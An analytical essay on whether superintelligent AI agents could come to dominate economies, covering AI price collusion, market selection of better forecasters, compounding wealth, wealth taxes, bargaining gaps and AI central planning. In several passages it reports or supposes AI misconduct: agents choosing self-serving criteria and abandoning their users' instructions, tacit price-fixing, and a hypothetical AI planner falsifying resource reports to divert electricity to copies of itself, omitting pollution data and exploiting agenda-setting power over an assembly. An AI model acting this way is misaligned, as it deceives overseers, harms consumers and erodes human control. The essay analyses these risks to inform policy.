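A settlement that satisfies every AI may still disappoint the people those AIs were supposed to represent. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents made peace by agreeing to a contest to decide whose version of the software performed best. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers conceded gracefully and abandoned the instructions their users had given them. In many truces, however, the agents did ask for a person to step in.

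### Whether more capable agents would collude more

Lee's sellers were small models that did almost no reasoning, so their prices are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would charge. Greater ability could raise or lower prices. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, the sellers stayed at 3.00 throughout, far above the most profitable price. More capable sellers would probably notice the mistake and collude better. They might also hide price cuts from one another better, which would make collusion harder to maintain.

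Some of the present obstacles to collusion come from AI sellers' incompetence. Lee found that prices settled in 102 of 120 games without a GPT seller but in only 11 of 100 games with one. GPT sellers kept edging towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals reacted, so prices kept changing. A superintelligence is unlikely to price so erratically, so customers would probably lose this protection.

Another concern is that competing companies might all rent agents built on the same model. When Anthropic started 30 such agents on one project at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their first piece of work the same name. Agents this alike may easily settle on a common price, but they can also fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same moment and reduced their own rewards. In another experiment, agents competing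 for space on a busy system sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

Greater intelligence does not automatically solve such problems. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine booking agents that reserve tables their users may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner although there are empty tables and each agent has done its job perfectly. Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers mostly train and test AI in a world that does not react to it, so a system can become extremely capable without learning to reach good arrangements with others.

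Their argument also gives a reason to expect some restraint. The more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason they have to change it. An agent that got rich by outbidding hasty buyers, for example, would soon face more careful ones. This protects the others only if they learn quickly enough, and Trivedi and colleagues note that people and institutions adapt much more slowly than AI systems do.

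### Keeping rivals competitive

A competition authority could start by counting AI models as well as companies. If four supermarkets take pricing advice from the same model, they may behave like a single seller. Requiring them to use different models might help, but Lee's results suggest two providers are not enough. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

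Hiding prices from rivals undermines collusion, because sellers cannot punish a price cut they cannot see. Public prices kept the sellers colluding in *Sticky Collusion* and gave Anthropic's agents prices to match. But customers need to see prices too, and a rival could pose as a customer. The remedy is also weaker when sellers are patient. Suppose four charger shops collude, and each values money next year at 95% of money now. A shop would gain from cutting its price only if it expected to keep the cut secret for more than six years. Hiding prices works better when sales vary for other reasons, because a shop that has a bad week cannot tell whether a rival has cheated and may start a price war by mistake.

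This need not conflict with Ely and Szentes's result, in which transparency keeps bad machines out of the market, because the two remedies concern different information. A buyer or an inspector can examine an AI's software even if competing sellers can't watch its prices.

Antitrust law has trouble with tacit collusion because it generally requires an agreement, and agents that match a public price have not made one. Lee's results suggest that it would also be hard to decide whom to punish. When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek charged a few hundredths less and earned more. If a court punished only the sellers that led prices up, it would miss the followers that gained the most.

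Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban written into the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, whereas an external system of enforcement did. Tomašev and colleagues propose several such external rules for markets in which agents trade with one another:

- Every agent would have an identity that it cannot forge, tied to a legal owner, so that one agent could not easily pose as several.
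- Agents would deposit money before taking on important tasks and lose it if an independent AI found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.
- Software would search the record of transactions for signs of price-fixing, such as trades that go round in a circle.
- Taxes would discourage any agent from accumulating excessive computing power.

They would also keep the details of the monitoring secret from the agents so that none could plan around it. They accept that no single measure is likely to be enough, and hope that different measures would fail for different reasons. A superintelligence that understood all the measures might find a weakness they shared, such as reliance on the AI that judges whether a deposit is lost.

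Competition can also work against safety. An agent that runs careful checks costs more to run and responds more slowly, so customers may prefer a reckless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but admit that the risks of a complicated task are hard to price in advance.

Speed is another hazard. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about agent economies, point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They expect AI personal assistants to negotiate with one another at similar speeds. Automatic pauses in trading could contain a crash, but somebody has to control them. If crashes became frequent, governments might put a single AI in charge of coordinating the others, and the economy would no longer depend on rivalry to keep that AI in check.

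### Dividing an economy

Rival AIs could stop competing without fixing prices, by each taking a different part of the economy. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two AI firms could each sell two goods, and each had lower costs for one of them. Without communicating, each stopped selling the good that its rival made more cheaply. Although this leaves each good with only one seller, it could be hard to forbid because it also lowers production costs and looks the same as efficient specialisation.

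One AI might run electricity, another food and another transport. None would dominate the economy alone, and each would depend on the other two. But a family that needed all three would have no alternative supplier for any of them, so it would be little better off than under a single ruler. Being able to switch between rivals does not always protect people either. In Thompson's model, people who could leave one AI for another lost zinc to both.

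Rivalry between great powers has sometimes failed to protect the people caught between them. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin, with no African state taking part, and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. Rivalry gave Siam, now Thailand, some protection. It lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region alone, partly because neither wanted the other to have it. Siam still gave up much of its land to both.

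Siam had a government that could negotiate with Britain and France, and each empire would have lost something if the other had taken the country. People living among rival AIs would need a similar position. A city that could decide every five years which AI ran its power grid would give the AIs something to compete for, as long as they had not already agreed on who would bid. People who owned shares in several of the rivals would receive part of the profits even if prices stayed high. Both arrangements depend on the AIs continuing to obey the courts.

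## Free markets: whether superior skill ends in owning everything

Suppose an AI agent does obey the courts. It never steals, lies or fixes prices, and it grows only by forecasting, bargaining and investing better than everyone else. Whether it ends up owning nearly everything depends on whether its gains keep compounding.

Economists have long studied a narrower version of this problem. They wanted to know whether investors with good judgement end up with most of the money, because market prices would then come to reflect good judgement too.

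### The market selection hypothesis

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman compared competition to natural selection, arguing that firms that behave as though they maximise profit have money to expand, while the rest shrink. Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964. He argued that any group that consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and increasingly influence prices. Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the argument sounded compelling for decades before anyone examined it formally.

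Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among equally patient traders, those who predict most accurately end up the most prosperous. Patience here means the discount factor, which determines how much of their wealth traders save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in complete markets, where people can bet on or insure against every event that might affect them, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not attitudes to risk, determine who still has any wealth in the long run.

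### A repeated bet

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) illustrates the result with two contracts, one of which pays out each round. Suppose one pays if it rains tomorrow and the other pays if it stays dry. Each trader splits their money between the contracts in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is, so someone who thinks rain has a 60% chance puts 60% of their money on rain.

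Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6. Mia believes it is 0.6, Tom believes it is 0.5, and each has $100. Mia bets $60 on rain and $40 on dry weather, while Tom bets $50 on each. They then split the $200 in proportion to what each bet on the actual outcome. If it rains, Mia gets about $109 and Tom gets $91. If it stays dry, Mia gets about $89 and Tom gets $111.

Tom's wealth as a fraction of Mia's therefore falls by a sixth after a wet day and rises by a quarter after a dry one. Because these changes multiply, the right way to average them is with logarithms:

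0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.020.

Tom loses about 2% a round relative to Mia. After 100 rounds with 60 wet days, he has about 13 cents for every dollar she has. The chance that luck puts him ahead is about 18% after 100 rounds and below one in a thousand after 1,000.

Small errors cost much less than large ones because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the error. If Tom had believed 0.59, he would have needed about 9,700 rounds to fall as far behind. If an AI could call each day's weather with 90% accuracy while everybody else still bet evenly, the others would lose about 31% a round relative to the AI. Starting with 1% of all the wealth, the AI would own half after 13 rounds, while someone with only Mia's advantage would need 228. A superintelligence would therefore gain fastest where events are predictable but people predict them badly, and it would gain little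 where events are close to random or people already forecast well.

### When the better forecaster does not win

Tom can make up for bad forecasts by saving more. In the model, a trader's long-run prospects depend on the logarithm of their discount factor minus a measure of their forecasting error, which for Tom is 0.020. If Mia reinvests 95% of her wealth each round and Tom reinvests 97%, his extra saving slightly more than offsets his forecasting error, and he eventually owns nearly everything.

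This exception is unlikely to help people against an AI. People have to spend money on food, while an AI could reinvest everything except its running costs. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley describe a trader who saves at least as large a share as anyone else and always bets according to the true odds. If nobody else's strategy is as good, this trader eventually controls all the wealth in the economy.

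The result can also fail if markets are incomplete, since a good forecaster may then have no way to bet against a bad one. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money. One trader knows this, and another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and the accurate trader can't profit from it. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of the total after ten rounds.

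*Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) compares a trader who knows how incomes behave with one who is still learning. In complete markets, the learner loses wealth. If both can trade only a risk-free bond, the learner gains wealth and the better-informed trader eventually borrows as much as the rules allow.

Governments could protect people by restricting financial trades. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) simulated two people whose incomes rise and fall in opposite directions. One has correct beliefs, and the other thinks their own chance of a bad year is 55% when it is 50%. The pessimist's average consumption fell by about 12% over 100 periods when betting was unrestricted, but rose by about 7% when they could trade only bonds, because they saved out of caution. A limit on borrowing would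 cap how much anyone could lose, and a charge on each trade would slow the losses.

Such rules also stop people from insuring themselves. Blume and colleagues judged each system by how the worse-off person fared under the worst combination of beliefs. By that standard, the bond-only market did better than free betting when beliefs could range from 45% to 55%, but free betting would have done better if everyone's beliefs had been within about a percentage point of the truth. The rules limit only what an agent wins by betting against people, not what it earns in other ways, such as inventing a cheaper way to make cement.

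People can also protect themselves by holding the whole market. On the first day, when 55% of the money is on rain, a third person could put 55% of their own money on rain and 45% on dry weather, and they would get back exactly what they put in, whatever the weather. Someone who copies the market's proportions every day never loses any of their share of the total to Mia, as long as they save as much as she does. Index funds, which buy a little of every listed company, work on the same principle. But a fund can buy only what is for sale, so if an agent never sold shares in its best businesses, the fund's investors would miss out on the most valuable part of the economy.

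Traders can also survive by refusing to bet. Blume and Easley describe research by Condie on traders who are unsure of the odds and choose the option with the least bad worst case. These traders can survive alongside perfect forecasters if the economy's total income is certain. If it isn't, somebody has to bear the risk and earns a return for doing so, and the cautious traders lose out.

Luck matters more when there are many traders. Ten coin tosses can turn out in 1,024 ways, so if 1,024 people each bet on a different sequence, one of them will call every toss correctly. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) proves a subtler version, in which traders who know the true odds lose everything to a huge and varied crowd whose members are all wrong. The crowd wins partly because its members expect high returns and so save more. Wealth still ends up with the few who happened to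 guess well, so this exception changes who owns everything but doesn't spread ownership more widely.

In practice the process may be slow. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found it "excessively slow" with realistic numbers, and found that slight differences in preferences could let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. The slowness is reassuring about human investors, whose forecasts differ only modestly, but less so about an agent whose forecasts are far better than anyone else's.

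### Compound growth and a wealth tax

Most wealth comes from producing things, so an agent could also get ahead by earning a higher return on ordinary investments. Suppose it starts with 1% of all wealth and spends nothing, while everyone else's wealth grows by 4% a year after they have paid for what they consume. The agent has to multiply its wealth by 99 relative to theirs to draw level. The number of years this takes is

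ln 99 / ln((1 + agent's return)/1.04).

At a return of 8% a year, the agent owns more than everyone else combined after about 122 years. At 30%, this takes about 21 years, and after another 21 years the agent owns 99% of everything.

The agent that started with $100,000 would need much longer. If everyone else owned $500 trillion in total, it would need about a century at 30% and nearly six centuries at 8%.

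An annual wealth tax could remove the advantage. If the agent earns 30% and then pays a fifth of its wealth in tax, it ends the year with 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04 times what it started with. Its wealth therefore grows by 4%, no faster than everyone else's. At a return of 8%, a tax of 3.7% would be enough. An income tax would have to be much higher. If the government took half of the agent's 30% return, the agent would still draw level in about 46 years. Limiting its growth to 4% would require a rate of about 87%.

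A 20% wealth tax would be far higher than those governments now charge, but it wouldn't require understanding what the agent is doing or how it makes its money. Someone would still have to find and value everything the agent owns, and collect the tax.

People could still get richer as their share of wealth shrank. By the time the agent with a 30% return was as rich as everyone else combined, everyone else would have 2.2 times as much as when it started, although they would be bidding against it for land.

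### Bargaining between unequal agents

A gap in bargaining ability can also shift money, even between two current models from the same company. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. An AI first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised, haggled and agreed deals in ordinary language on the company's messaging system, without consulting the employees.

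The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods.

The stronger model, Opus, got better deals than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are substantial given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. In the mixed markets, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

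The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight of those surveyed had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

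The volunteers were colleagues in a friendly market, and Opus may have done well partly by choosing better opportunities, in which case the results overstate its skill at haggling. Still, a dealer who bought and resold one item would make about $5 more with Opus than with Haiku, or roughly a quarter of the mean price. A dealer who could repeat that every week would soon be much richer than competitors.

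The gain from bargaining skill is limited. If the bike's owner would accept $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80, even a perfect negotiator can gain only the $50 between those figures. The other side ends up no worse off than if there had been no deal. If a second buyer offers $60, the owner can hold out for at least that much. An agent could gain more only by changing what people thought the bike was worth, which is persuasion and might amount to fraud.

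People who don't notice that they are losing have no reason to switch agents or stop trading. The pessimist that Blume and colleagues simulated also blames the losses on bad luck and expects to prosper. Tom would have slightly more evidence that something was wrong. After 100 rounds he would have seen about 60 wet days where he expected 50, enough to make a careful person suspicious, but most of his losses would already have happened.

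### When a lead keeps growing

Assuming fixed returns of 8% or 30% does not show whether a leader's advantage would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this question using two rival economies that both have AGI. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds on itself so strongly that the follower has no workable way to catch up in time. The model concerns countries or blocs of countries, so it is only indirect evidence about a single agent in a market.

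Sytsma tracks how the two economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A lead can reinforce itself in several ways. Better AI may help build still better AI. Wider use may produce data and experience that improve the AI, which leads to still wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The richer economy can also buy more chips, run more AI and become richer still.

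Other forces close the gaps. Knowledge leaks, followers copy, and the leader eventually runs out of new uses for its AI. The flywheel wins if

βρ > λₓλ_z,

where β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps would shrink on their own. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year. The right-hand side is then 0.04, so the lead keeps growing if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

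A shortage of chips holds the leader back at first but can later protect its lead, because the leader can afford to build more capacity and the follower can't. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it affects whether the gap eventually closes only if hardware is also scarce.

Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows the percentage of simulations with each outcome after 20 years.

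| Head start | Investment | Stable, so the gap tends to close | Unstable, but the gap is under 100-fold | Leader's income is 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
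| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes how often the gap tends to close. In the middle group, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. For the leader to go from equality to a 100-fold gap in that time, the leader's wealth would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's, the same difference as between the agent earning 30% and people whose wealth grows by 4%.

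Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an AI whose lead in quality reinforced itself. Another 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depended on the flywheel alone.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The number that determines whether a lead in AI quality grows or shrinks on its own could fall anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. About five-eighths of the simulations therefore had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption. Roughly 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5–6% of the rest. The second figure is more relevant to someone who doubts that AI can keep extending its own lead.

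The upper limit of 0.5 depends on a guess about imitation. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the gain would stay with the leader after others had copied what they could. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and expansion. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of cases with self-reinforcing AI and 68% of other cases. Acting earlier worked better, especially against self-reinforcing AI. For a government facing a single agent, this favours a wealth tax that starts while the agent is still small.

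### Market depth, entry and imitation

As a successful investor gets richer, its bets move prices closer to its own beliefs, and its share of wealth grows more slowly. In the rain market, the price of a contract that pays $1 if it rains is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Mia owns 1% of the money and everyone else bets like Tom, the price is about 50 cents, and her share of total wealth grows by about 2% a round. Once she owns half, the price is 55 cents and her share grows by 0.5% a round. At 90%, the price is 59 cents and her share barely grows.

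Real markets limit large investors in a similar way. The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is famous for its high returns. But it has limited its size and paid out profits to its investors because larger trades would move prices against it.

This brake doesn't protect people who keep making bad bets. Tom loses 2% a round relative to Mia whether she owns 1% of the money or 90%. Her growth slows only because Tom and people like him have little left to lose.

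An agent can also move into new industries when the old ones become crowded, but eventually the size of the whole economy limits its growth. Once it owns half of all wealth, total wealth must grow by 17% a year for it to keep earning 30% while other people's wealth grows by 4%. Perhaps a superintelligence could make an economy grow that fast. If it couldn't, its return would have to fall, or it would have to start taking wealth from other people.

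High profits also attract competitors, but new bakeries offer little protection against an agent with lower costs. If it can bake a loaf for half what anyone else spends, it can charge slightly less than they do and still make a large profit. Competitors have to copy its methods before they can bring the price down, and even then they might prefer to keep prices high too.

How much wealth an agent ends up with depends heavily on how quickly competitors copy its advantage. The agent in the example starts with 1% of all wealth and earns 30% a year. If competitors catch up after five years and its return falls to 4%, its share stops growing at about 3%. If they need ten years, it stops at about 9%. This assumes that the agent has only one advantage to copy. A superintelligence could spend those years inventing the next one, so competitors would have to match its ability to invent, probably with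 AI of their own.

The rules of a free market can also prevent copying. Patents usually last 20 years, almost as long as this agent takes to own as much as everyone else combined. A legislature could shorten the term for inventions made by AI, but the agent might then keep its methods secret. Secrecy would work better for a process inside a locked factory than for a product competitors can buy and take apart.

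## Planned economies: whether a plan could work and who would control it

Abolishing private ownership of production would stop an agent's wealth from compounding, because the agent couldn't buy one steelworks after another. Somebody would still have to decide where the steel went. Economists have argued for a century about whether a planning office could do that sensibly, but they have paid much less attention to who would control the office.

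### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in a 1920 essay, *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Suppose a country has enough spare steel for either a railway bridge or a hospital. In a market, a builder can add up the cost of steel, cranes and labour in money and compare the total with what people will pay for the result. Mises argued that steel and cranes have meaningful prices only because their owners trade them. If the community owns them all, nobody trades them, and the planner has no common unit for comparing tonnes of steel with hours of labour. Truitt and Busk (2026), in *The Calculation Debate in a New Century*, give a current version of the Austrian position, which is that without private property in the means of production, a decision-maker can't work out whether a project's benefits are likely to exceed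 its costs, or check afterwards whether they did.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. If the planning board priced steel at $500 a tonne, and factories ordered 12 million tonnes when the steelworks offered only 10 million, the board would raise the price until the two figures matched. Factory managers would respond to the board's prices as private firms respond to market prices, while consumer goods and labour would stay in ordinary markets. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange proposed using a computer to solve the equations for all the prices.

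Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that solving a planner's equations is easier than getting the data for them, which no single mind ever has. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge changes daily, and national statistics leave it out because they combine goods that differ in quality or location. People can't put some of what they know into words. Prices let them use this knowledge without reporting it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without hearing about the mine.

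### The arithmetic of a plan

Planners can calculate how much each industry has to produce with a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed. Suppose a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity to make, a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel, and households need 100 units of each. If s is the total output of steel and e is the total output of electricity, then

s = 100 + 0.1e

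e = 100 + 0.2s.

The answer is about 112 units of steel and 122 of electricity. A real plan has vastly more equations. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that computers would finish a fully detailed plan for the next year in 30,000 years, according to Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?*

Computing power is a much smaller obstacle today. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran a planner of this kind against a simulated market in an invented economy with 150 industries. The planner's average loss score was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the market (lower is better). But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. Only the planner used the full table of what each industry needs from the others, and in a typical run about 40% of industries in the simulated market had no firms.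 The experiment therefore can't establish that planning beats a market, though it does show that the calculations are manageable.

### An AI planner called Max

The law professor Edward Parson (2020), in *Max*, sets the computing problem aside by imagining an AI called Max that has unlimited processing power. Max runs an economy in which people still work, manage firms and choose what to buy. Parson considers three versions.

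Quantity Max tells every firm what it will receive and what it must deliver. The totals always match, but Parson rejects this version because managers who know things that Max doesn't can cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat the staff. More computing power does not remove that temptation.

Price Max sets every price and lets firms organise their own work. Managers keep part of the profit, so they have a reason to reduce waste. But Max has to work out what a market would have revealed about every resource and customer. The state also has to suppress black markets, where people would trade at other prices.

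Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy. For example, if a power company agrees to buy coal at $100 a tonne, Max might add a tax of $80 for the damage from burning it. Max would also tax away profits that came only from market power. Parson finds this version the most promising because the market gathers most of the information.

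Even with unlimited computing, then, the best version of Max relies on markets, which is a point in Hayek's favour. But markets don't limit Max's power much. An AI that can add any tax or subsidy to any sale can ruin a firm or make its owner rich without owning anything itself.

### Turning local knowledge into central data

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) doubt that local knowledge has to stay local. Sensors, sales records and AI trained on the work of skilled employees can turn much of what a shopkeeper knows into data that a head office can copy. In the 1980s, the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields was already using a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples.

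Their model compares a chain of cafés that belong to head office with a chain in which each manager owns a café. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because they could still profit from that knowledge if they fell out with head office. Central ownership has the advantage that head office can coordinate the cafés. Suppose there are N cafés and head office can process information about K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is more productive whenever

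λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.5, the formula shows that central ownership is better if λ is above about 15 when head office can process only ten cafés, or above about 1.5 when it can process all 100. Central ownership might also be better at lower values of λ, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But all this assumes that head office can acquire the managers' knowledge. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected.

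Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, which would weaken the limits on firm size that Coase described. In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise came before modern AI, so it is better evidence about computers in general than about AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list obstacles to centralisation, including rare situations with little data, delays in communication, and laws that require a human decision. They expect the technical obstacles to matter less as AI improves.

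Planning within a huge company is still different from planning a national economy. Mises Wire's *Why AI and Big Data Cannot Plan an Economy* points out that Amazon and Walmart plan their logistics using prices for land, labour and capital that come from outside the company. If either absorbed the whole economy, it would lose those prices.

### Preferences that only real choices reveal

The strongest current Austrian reply is that some of the information a planner needs doesn't exist yet. People discover what they want partly by choosing, so better sensors can't collect their preferences in advance. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that no amount of data about what customers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want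 it partly because it existed.

Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke argue against Max in Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* that a simulated market can't reproduce a real one, where people lose their own money when they are wrong. They add that people who expect a planner to interfere may hoard goods, barter or stop investing, which makes the planner's data unreliable. Some people in the AI industry agree that intelligence isn't the main obstacle. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek and blames the failure of central planning on the nature of productive knowledge.

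However, a planner could also put a new music player in the shops and see whether anyone bought it, since customers in Lange's system spend real money, as they do under Pigovian Max. A planner would find it harder to reproduce the variety of a market. If a single planner turns down an idea, nobody in the country gets to try it, whereas a market has thousands of investors who can each back an idea that everyone else thinks is foolish.

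The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) that greater computing power won't make planning easier, because millions of AI agents will trade with one another and make the economy more complicated. But he assumes that no AI will be far ahead of the others, which would be false if a superintelligence had a large lead.

Even if the Austrians are right, they have shown only that a plan would work badly. The Soviet government kept control of its economy for more than sixty years after its first five-year plan began in 1928, despite chronic shortages. An AI that cared about output could also keep markets wherever they were useful, as Pigovian Max does. Inefficiency might therefore make an AI's subjects poorer without making the AI less powerful.

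### Choosing the plan's objective

Mises set aside the question of control in his 1920 essay, where he called how the planning body would represent the community "of subsidiary importance". Control matters much more if a superintelligence does the planning or advises the planners.

A plan needs an objective, and small changes to that objective can redirect enormous resources. Parson suggests that people could settle most of Max's objective by choosing four numbers, which would set how much weight to give to equality, to the future, to avoiding risk, and to things such as clean air compared with material consumption.

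The weight a plan gives to the future depends on its discount rate. If the plan discounts later benefits by 5% a year, a benefit of $100 million in 30 years counts as $23 million today. At 1% a year, it counts as $74 million. An AI that wanted more power stations and data centres would only have to persuade a committee to adopt the lower rate, not to approve any data centres. It could make respectable arguments for the lower rate based on fairness to future generations.

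Parson assumes that people still control Max, but considers capture the biggest risk to its objective. Anyone who could tilt Max's decisions even slightly would gain unprecedented power. Limiting the political decision to four numbers makes it harder to slip in favours for a particular firm, but turning those numbers into a tax on a tonne of coal takes many technical steps, most of which the AI would carry out itself.

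### Supplying the reports

Planners also need to know what factories can make and what they need, and the people who supply this information can easily defeat a plan, as Soviet managers did. The managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and they could meet them with goods that were little use to anyone. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output in tonnes. When planners set targets for sheet glass in tonnes, factories made it too thick, and when they switched to square metres, factories made it so thin that it broke.

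These managers knew more about their own factories than the planners did, though they weren't cleverer. An AI agent that ran a factory and wrote its reports would be both better informed and cleverer. In the steel and electricity example, suppose the agent reports that a unit of steel takes 0.3 units of electricity when it really takes 0.2. The planner solves the equations again and orders about 113 units of steel and 134 of electricity. The plan still balances, and households still get their 100 units of each. But the steelworks receives 34 units of electricity and needs only 23, so the agent can use the other 11 for something else, such as running more copies of itself.

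An inspector might catch this by comparing several steelworks, but not if the same AI writes all their reports, because every report will then give the requirement as 0.3. The electricity meters won't reveal the lie either, because the steelworks does use all 34 units. The inspector would have to find out what the electricity was used for.

Parson hopes that sensors, penalties for lying and well-designed incentives would keep reports honest enough, but calls this a contestable assumption. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, participants that exaggerated their figures ended up worse off than honest ones. But the simulation covered only one pattern of exaggeration under one set of penalties, and it did not show that a group lying together would also end up worse off.

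If the AI is the planner, it can influence the reports by choosing what to ask. For example, if it doesn't collect data on the water downstream of a mine, it won't receive reports of pollution there. The omission would be easy to defend, since no planner can measure everything.

### Rejecting the plan

Requiring an elected assembly to approve each plan could keep people in control, but how much control they have depends on what happens when the assembly rejects a plan. Suppose last year's plan then stays in force. Because the economy has changed, that plan is now worth only 60 to the public, while the best possible plan would be worth 100. An AI planner can propose one worth 61 and use the remaining 39 for its own purposes. The assembly does better by accepting, even if it knows exactly what the AI is doing.

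Political scientists call this agenda-setting power, and it grows as the alternative gets worse. If the assembly has rejected three plans in a row and the old plan is now worth only 40, the AI can keep 59. The AI might also let the planning office's human staff shrink until nobody is left who could write another plan.

The assembly wouldn't know that 100 was possible. It would see a plan slightly better than last year's and might conclude that the planner had done well. The plan would have millions of entries, so members could check only a few, and they would probably need an AI to explain those.

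### Comparing a plan with a market

A plan has fewer points of control than a market. In a market, an AI that grows by lawful trade has to deal with thousands of firms over many years. Under a plan, one minister's decision could give it influence over all of them. But a single point of control is also easier to guard, because inspectors would know which computers to watch and which to switch off. A market can have a hidden point of control if most firms rent the same AI model.

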